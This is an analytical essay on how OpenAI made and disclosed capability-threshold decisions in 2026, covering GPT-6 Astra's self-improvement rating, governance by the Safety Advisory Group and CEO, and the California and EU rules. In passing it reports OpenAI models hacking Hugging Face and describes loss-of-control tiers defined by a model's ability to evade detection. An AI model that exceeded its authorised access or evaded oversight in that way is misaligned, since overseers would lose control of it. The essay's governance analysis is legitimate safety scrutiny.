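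Two METR researchers and a colleague then calculated how fast the score was falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used 13 released models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, and left out a newer internal model. It found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and would take just under one at the new rate.

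The acceleration is more certain than its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. He doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of dividing text into tokens that it adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the switch would have hidden some progress and made the trend before 2026 look too flat. Correcting for this would reduce the factor of seven, but the switch wouldn't explain the steep fall since February, because the method has presumably not changed since then.

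### Whether "not High" fits this evidence

The "not High" findings fit the evidence from 2025 well. o3 and GPT-5 failed more than half of the routine code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made, and the time horizons METR measured were a few hours at most. Mowshowitz also points out that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's measure shows no sudden change in the pace of that research.

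The judgement on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is much harder to assess. OpenAI's best defence is that a day of an agent's work isn't equivalent to a day of an engineer's work. An agent can run all night on an idea that a person would have dropped in ten minutes, and researchers may give agents jobs that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. Even in October, agents working on their own failed more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which would be unacceptable in a strong mid-career engineer. The fall in log-perplexity could also have come from more computing power, better data or human ideas, and better pretraining could have produced better agents instead of the other way round.

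The opposing case starts by comparing the present with 2024, as the threshold requires. If researchers get 3.1 days of machine work per day, the machines match one full-time assistant as long as a machine day is worth about a third of an engineer's day. That is a low bar for a model that resolves 78% of bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days. The failure rate on unaided tasks also matters less than it seems, because the definition describes an assistant, whom the researcher can correct and redirect. OpenAI had restricted internal use of Astra in August, so much of the machine work it counted in early September must have come from older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had also placed below High.

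On this evidence, the case for High in September looks slightly stronger than the case against. The 3.1 figure is OpenAI's closest published measurement of the threshold, and it points towards High by a wide margin unless machine days are worth very little. OpenAI may have had good reasons to discount it, such as internal data on how much faster projects finish. But it explained its decision with a debugging score and did not mention how its researchers' work had changed since 2024.

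### Why OpenAI made no precautionary designation

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while describing it as "on the cusp" of the capability. Astra's debugging score appears to put it in a similar position in self-improvement, but OpenAI does not explain in the Astra card why it handled the model differently.

The burden of safeguards doesn't explain the difference. For High capability in this category, the framework's table lists only security controls, which protect a model against theft, and OpenAI already had to apply those to models it treated as High in biology or cybersecurity. Treating Astra as High would therefore have added almost no burden (S in the earlier calculation). From a narrow safeguards point of view, it would also have prevented almost no harm (H), because the controls were already in place.

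A precautionary High designation would still have left Critical as the open question, as it did in cybersecurity. The Astra card includes tests for Critical in biology and cybersecurity but none in self-improvement, and that gap would have become hard to defend. OpenAI would also have been telling governments and competitors that it could not rule out that its models were already speeding up its research substantially. It had commercial and political reasons to avoid saying this, but concealment is an unconvincing explanation because OpenAI voluntarily published the 3.1 figure and the pretraining data.

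A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI was confident in its judgment. To find out what its models can do in biology, it would have to run long trials with novices, but its managers can see how their own researchers work. If that is why OpenAI was confident, it should have published what the managers saw.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI's run of "not High" findings ended on 17 November, 75 days after the Astra launch. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High. OpenAI now separates the tests it uses to assess High in this category from those it reports only for information, as it does in biology. It has also added a threat model for self-improvement, which Mowshowitz covers in his commentary on the card. For GPT-6 Astra, it had published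 threat models only for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity.

The timing makes the September finding look fragile. GPT-6.2 Astra may have crossed a threshold that GPT-6 Astra had missed, which would be unsurprising if GPT-6 Astra fell short by only one or two bugs. But the threshold concerns the whole change since 2024, so one product update should rarely decide whether a model meets it. GPT-6 Astra was probably either already High or very near it.

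The threshold above High is Critical. One version of it is a fivefold speed-up in model progress since 2024, sustained for several months. Cotra and Denain measured an acceleration of more than fivefold that had lasted about nine months by November, so it might seem to qualify.

The sevenfold acceleration in pretraining progress does not meet the Critical threshold, for two reasons. First, it was measured by log-perplexity on unseen text, which captures only pretraining, while the framework's example of a generational improvement, the step from o1 to o3, came mainly from reinforcement learning. Pretraining had barely been improving, so a sevenfold acceleration there is a much smaller change in overall model progress. Second, the Critical definition requires the model to cause the acceleration through fully automated research, and OpenAI's researchers were still directing the work. Pachocki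 also places the possible "avalanche" of pretraining advances in the future, as early as 2027.

A better check on the Critical threshold would be the time between generations, but OpenAI has not defined a generation beyond that one example. It released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its models are improving at an ordinary pace or approaching the speed the framework describes, depending on which of those releases count as a new generation.

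## Who signs off and what the public is shown

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement without publishing the score that would have counted as High. How much outsiders can trust a judgment like this depends on who made it, who could have overruled it, and how much of the reasoning OpenAI publishes.

### The chain of decision

OpenAI sets out the powers of each body in Appendix B of its framework:

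| Body | Who chooses it | What it can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | OpenAI Leadership, for one-year terms that it can renew | Assess a model's capability and the risk left after safeguards; recommend next steps and explain why | Can't block a decision or hold it up |
| SAG chair | OpenAI Leadership; the role is meant to rotate | Settle SAG's decisions; work with Leadership on an urgent response | Has no power over Leadership |
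| OpenAI Leadership (the CEO or a person the CEO designates) | The board chooses the CEO | Make all final decisions, accept remaining risk, fund the work, decide without SAG | The board may reverse its decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the full board | The committee is part of the board | The committee can review decisions and require reports; the board can reverse a decision or order a different course | Neither has to review any particular decision |

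The appendix contains no voting rule for SAG. If five of its seven members thought a model was High and the chair disagreed, the chair could decide that it was not High, and the text would not require anyone to tell the CEO or the board committee that most of the group disagreed.

It is also unclear whether the CEO can change a capability finding. In the main text, SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, which Leadership can approve or reject. On that reading, a CEO who disagreed with SAG would have to release a model that was on record as High. But Appendix B gives Leadership "all final decisions" and allows it to act without SAG, so a CEO could presumably decide the capability question too. The first reading would protect the public better, because the company would have a record that SAG had been overruled.

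OpenAI explains the power to act without SAG by saying that the group should not be able to "filibuster". That worry is reasonable, since a committee could otherwise block a decision by never reaching a conclusion. But the power also applies when SAG isn't stalling, and it isn't needed for emergencies because the appendix has a separate fast track for urgent reports.

As with decisions about models, SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides. The rewrite that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August would therefore need the CEO's approval, unless OpenAI changes the procedure first.

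The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected to this concentration of power in April 2025. It proposed that the Preparedness team, SAG, Leadership and the board each be able to stop a release or a training run. Under version 2, only Leadership and the board can. Four vetoes would produce more false alarms, but the resulting delays would be minor compared with severe harm as OpenAI defines it. A smaller change would be to notify the board committee whenever the CEO departs from SAG's advice. At present the committee can ask for that information, but it has to know there is something to ask about.

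### Who holds the roles

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, so he makes the final decision unless he has designated someone else. OpenAI doesn't name SAG's members or its chair in the framework.

The board committee's membership is better known, although some accounts of it are out of date. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Coggins and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Altman was co-leading the committee that oversees his own decisions, but they relied on OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which listed him with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee was therefore more independent than they thought. Their concern still applies to the full board, which can reverse the CEO's decisions and on which Altman also sat.

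The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the board and the committee on 9 September 2026, six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's threshold decisions do poorly by that standard, and so does the committee's work, since the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the committee's reviews.

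### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the company divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. OpenAI described this as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

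OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin acknowledged she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that there are separate leaders for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain has it, and that SAG sees the evidence for every category.

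Neither version would breach OpenAI's framework, which gives the Preparedness team no part in the decision and doesn't specify who compiles the Capabilities Report. The arrangement could still affect the quality of the judgments, because one group responsible for all three categories would be more likely than three separate groups to notice inconsistencies, such as the different treatment of GPT-5 in biology and GPT-6 Astra in self-improvement. There is no public evidence that the change affected a finding, though OpenAI announced its first doubts about a Critical model on 7 August, about a week after the reported date.

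In May 2026 OpenAI listed a "Head of Preparedness" among the officials who could propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, but the spokesperson's statement, as Constantin quotes it, doesn't mention that post.

### Three documents, one of them public

Three documents record a threshold decision, and readers of OpenAI's announcements can easily confuse them. The Capabilities Report and the record OpenAI promises to keep of SAG's decision and reasoning are internal, while the system card is public.

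Employees can get slightly more information than the public by asking for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendations on capability and safeguards, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches through an internal procedure, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

Some press reports said that OpenAI would publish the internal reports themselves, but the framework contains no such commitment. OpenAI promises to release "information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments. That information is to include:

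- the scope of the testing;
- the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category;
- its reasoning for the decision to deploy;
- any other facts about the model that were decisive;
- for a model beyond the High threshold, the safeguards it has put in place.

OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow other reasons, and OpenAI doesn't promise to mark what it has removed.

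The list omits indicative thresholds, SAG's recommendation, and any disagreement between SAG and the CEO, all of which matter for judging a threshold decision. OpenAI promises to explain why it released a model, which is different from explaining how it judged what the model can do. A card could discuss at length why the safeguards are good enough and give only one sentence on why SAG thought the model was High.

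The promise also covers only deployments. If OpenAI found a model to be Critical and then shelved it, the framework would not require it to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI voluntarily announced its doubts about Astra before release.

Voluntary disclosures can also be unreliable because they are out of date. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of an international scheme for reporting on AI safety practices. The report said that OpenAI graded its models' capabilities and their risk after safeguards in a scorecard. On the same day, OpenAI issued version 2 of its framework, which abolished that scorecard.

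### What OpenAI disclosed about each model

The main decisions since April 2025 differ a good deal in how much a reader can check:

| Model | Published finding | Who is said to have decided | Scores and thresholds | SAG's reasoning | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | Nobody | No system card | None | No system card to report it |
| o3 and o4-mini | Not High in any category | SAG | Scores and human baselines, but no baseline marked as a threshold | Verdict only | METR |
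| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | OpenAI | Scores and human baselines | OpenAI's reasons only | SecureBio, Signature Science, UK AI Security Institute |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not High, even after hostile fine-tuning | SAG | Scores and baselines; OpenAI did not share its thresholds with METR | Verdict only | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method |
| GPT-5 | Treated as High in biology | OpenAI | Scores, with one threshold labelled | OpenAI's reasons only | SecureBio, METR |
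| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not High in cybersecurity | SAG | Scores, but no pass marks | Verdict and recommendations | Irregular |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity | OpenAI; SAG judged the safeguards | Scores, but no pass marks | Verdict on safeguards only | Irregular, CAISI, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-6 Astra | High in biology as a precaution; Critical in cybersecurity; below High in self-improvement | OpenAI | Scores in all three categories; numerical thresholds only in biology | OpenAI's reasons only | SecureBio, Irregular |

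In 2025 OpenAI tended to attribute findings of "not High" to SAG and precautionary High designations to the company. This may only be a drafting habit, but it fits the framework, which doesn't list a precautionary designation among SAG's possible outcomes. OpenAI's published reasons don't make clear whether SAG recommended the precautionary designations.

None of these accounts mentions a vote or a dissenting member. That could mean SAG's members always agreed, or that OpenAI leaves disagreements out.

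The account of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to showing what SAG thought. OpenAI published SAG's recommendations along with the verdict, so readers could see what SAG had doubts about. Doing the same for every model would take a paragraph each and reveal no dangerous information.

Withholding the thresholds is harder to excuse. OpenAI published numerical thresholds for GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, and biology is probably the field where careless disclosure is most dangerous, so safety is a weak reason for withholding the pass mark on a test of debugging OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI may worry that publishing the mark would attract arguments about whether it was too high, but those arguments are the main benefit of publishing it.

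The framework commits OpenAI to outside testing only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper tests, and then only "when available and feasible". SAG can also choose to ask independent experts to comment on its evidence, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish their comments.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It published version 2 of the framework the next day.

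Version 2 defines "frontier" only by giving o1 and o3 as examples. If it were unclear whether the framework covered a release like GPT-4.1, SAG would decide.

On substance, OpenAI was probably right about GPT-4.1. Two days later it released o3, which was stronger in most respects, and SAG found that o3 was below High. It would be surprising if GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that o3 had not.

OpenAI decides whether to leave a model out before any of the disclosure described above. Readers can look at o3's scores and disagree with SAG, but for GPT-4.1 they had only the label to disagree with. OpenAI's promise to publish applies to "major deployments", and deciding what counts as major is another judgment, so a fully tested model could in principle be released without a card. A short public note for each excluded model, naming the assessed model it resembles and giving a few comparative scores,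 would fix most of these problems.

### What the law adds

Some disclosure has been mandatory since January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect. According to a summary by TensorFeed, before deploying a model, a developer must publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act protects employees who raise concerns about compliance, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

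The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a route by which companies can show that they meet the EU AI Act. It asks developers of the most capable models for a safety framework and for a report on each model, which goes to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to answer both sets of rules. It differs from the Preparedness Framework in ways that affect threshold decisions:

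| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, among other severe harms |
| Models covered | Releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Models that meet legal definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training |
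| Risk areas | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Record of the decision | SAG's decision and reasoning, kept internally | A written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions that would undermine it |
| Development at the top level | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical standards | Continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
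| Changes to the text | Review at least once a year | Material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |

OpenAI kept its High and Critical definitions for cybersecurity and biology almost word for word but renamed the thresholds Tier 2 and Tier 3. It also put its precautionary practice in writing.

The requirement to write down what would undermine a decision is the most useful addition, because a precautionary designation under the Preparedness Framework has no end point. OpenAI must also consider every six months whether to update its EU reports on its most capable models. But it may skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days, so a model may no longer be among the most capable by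 the time its six-month review is due.

The order to halt development at Critical appears in the Preparedness Framework but not in the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as the safety framework that California requires. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its rules over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it relied on the Preparedness Framework. Anyone making a similar complaint about the halt would now have to explain why a promise made only in the older document binds the company under the Act. OpenAI could reply that it must still keep remaining risk at an acceptable level, but meeting that requirement is a matter of judgment, unlike following an instruction to "halt further development."

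The same applies to the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The newer document includes self-improvement under loss of control and drops the comparison to giving every researcher a mid-career research engineer. Its Tier 2 describes a model that works roughly as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. A model could meet the Preparedness definition of High by being a very good assistant while showing no ability to evade detection.

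California law has rules on redaction that the Preparedness Framework lacks. Companies may withhold material for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those reasons permit, and keep the full version for five years. California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This partly covers dangerous models that are never released, although the public doesn't see the summaries.

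Some of what the EU expects may be in documents that outsiders can't read, because the Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains for EU purposes. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter includes a heading for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. OpenAI's summary gives no such estimates, which would have been valuable in the spring of 2026, a few months before the first Critical finding.

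In Europe, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and its directors also oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the directors think a model is too dangerous for Europe but Altman has approved it.

### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI's framework guarantees no safety practice. They grade its provisions using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes people more or less likely to do. For example, a locked door "refuses" entry, while a sign only discourages it. Only the grades "demand" and "refuse" describe provisions that nobody can work around.

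Coggins and colleagues analyse the provisions on SAG, Leadership and the board committee and find only one that is stronger than a request, the clause that stops SAG from blocking Leadership. The provisions that constrain Leadership, including the board's oversight, are all requests. On this reading, the framework's strongest provision protects the CEO's freedom to act. They add that the board's one public attempt to hold the CEO to account failed when Altman returned within days of his dismissal in November 2023.

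The best reply to Coggins and colleagues is that their test is too strict. They say the framework can't demand anything because it is materially only a PDF file, but a law is also only a text. A rule gets its force from people who are able and willing to act when someone breaks it, so a policy isn't empty just because it depends on people.

OpenAI's conduct also deserves some weight. It put safeguards on models it had not shown to be High, and it delayed training runs when it began to doubt that Astra was below Critical. California's Act, which took effect after Coggins and colleagues had written their paper, gave the state's attorney general a reason to read OpenAI's promises closely.

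These points weaken the argument but don't defeat it. The Act can hold OpenAI to what it has written, but Appendix B says that the CEO makes the final decision, so a CEO who overruled SAG, accepted the remaining risk and released a High model would be using a power the text grants. A $1 million penalty would also be small for a company of OpenAI's size, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt more. Coggins and colleagues are right that OpenAI has guaranteed very little, but their method examines the text and not the decisions, so it can't show how OpenAI will behave.

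### Who else might check

If the formal chain ends with the CEO, much depends on whether employees and outsiders can raise concerns. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the board committee, SAG and another advisory body, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up and work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

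The letter gives one side of a dispute. The three deny leaking to the press and maintain that they acted within their mandates. The letter isn't evidence that anyone overruled SAG or altered a threshold finding. Still, OpenAI's procedure for reporting breaches works only if employees believe they can use it safely, and a sudden dismissal that colleagues don't understand is likely to discourage them, whatever the reasons for it.

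Korbak and colleagues also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

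The pilot's subject matter is a bigger limitation for threshold decisions. OpenAI asked the assessors to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These are important, especially after the Hugging Face hack, but they mainly concern whether OpenAI can control a model it has already judged dangerous. Assessors could check that judgment without exposing any sensitive test if OpenAI let them read the Capabilities Report and SAG's recorded reasoning, and publish whether the public account matches them.

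OpenAI has also proposed documenting its reasoning earlier. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the 2025 framework, most of the paperwork comes just before release, when a product is ready and a delay is expensive. A safety case written during training would let SAG raise objections before then. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.
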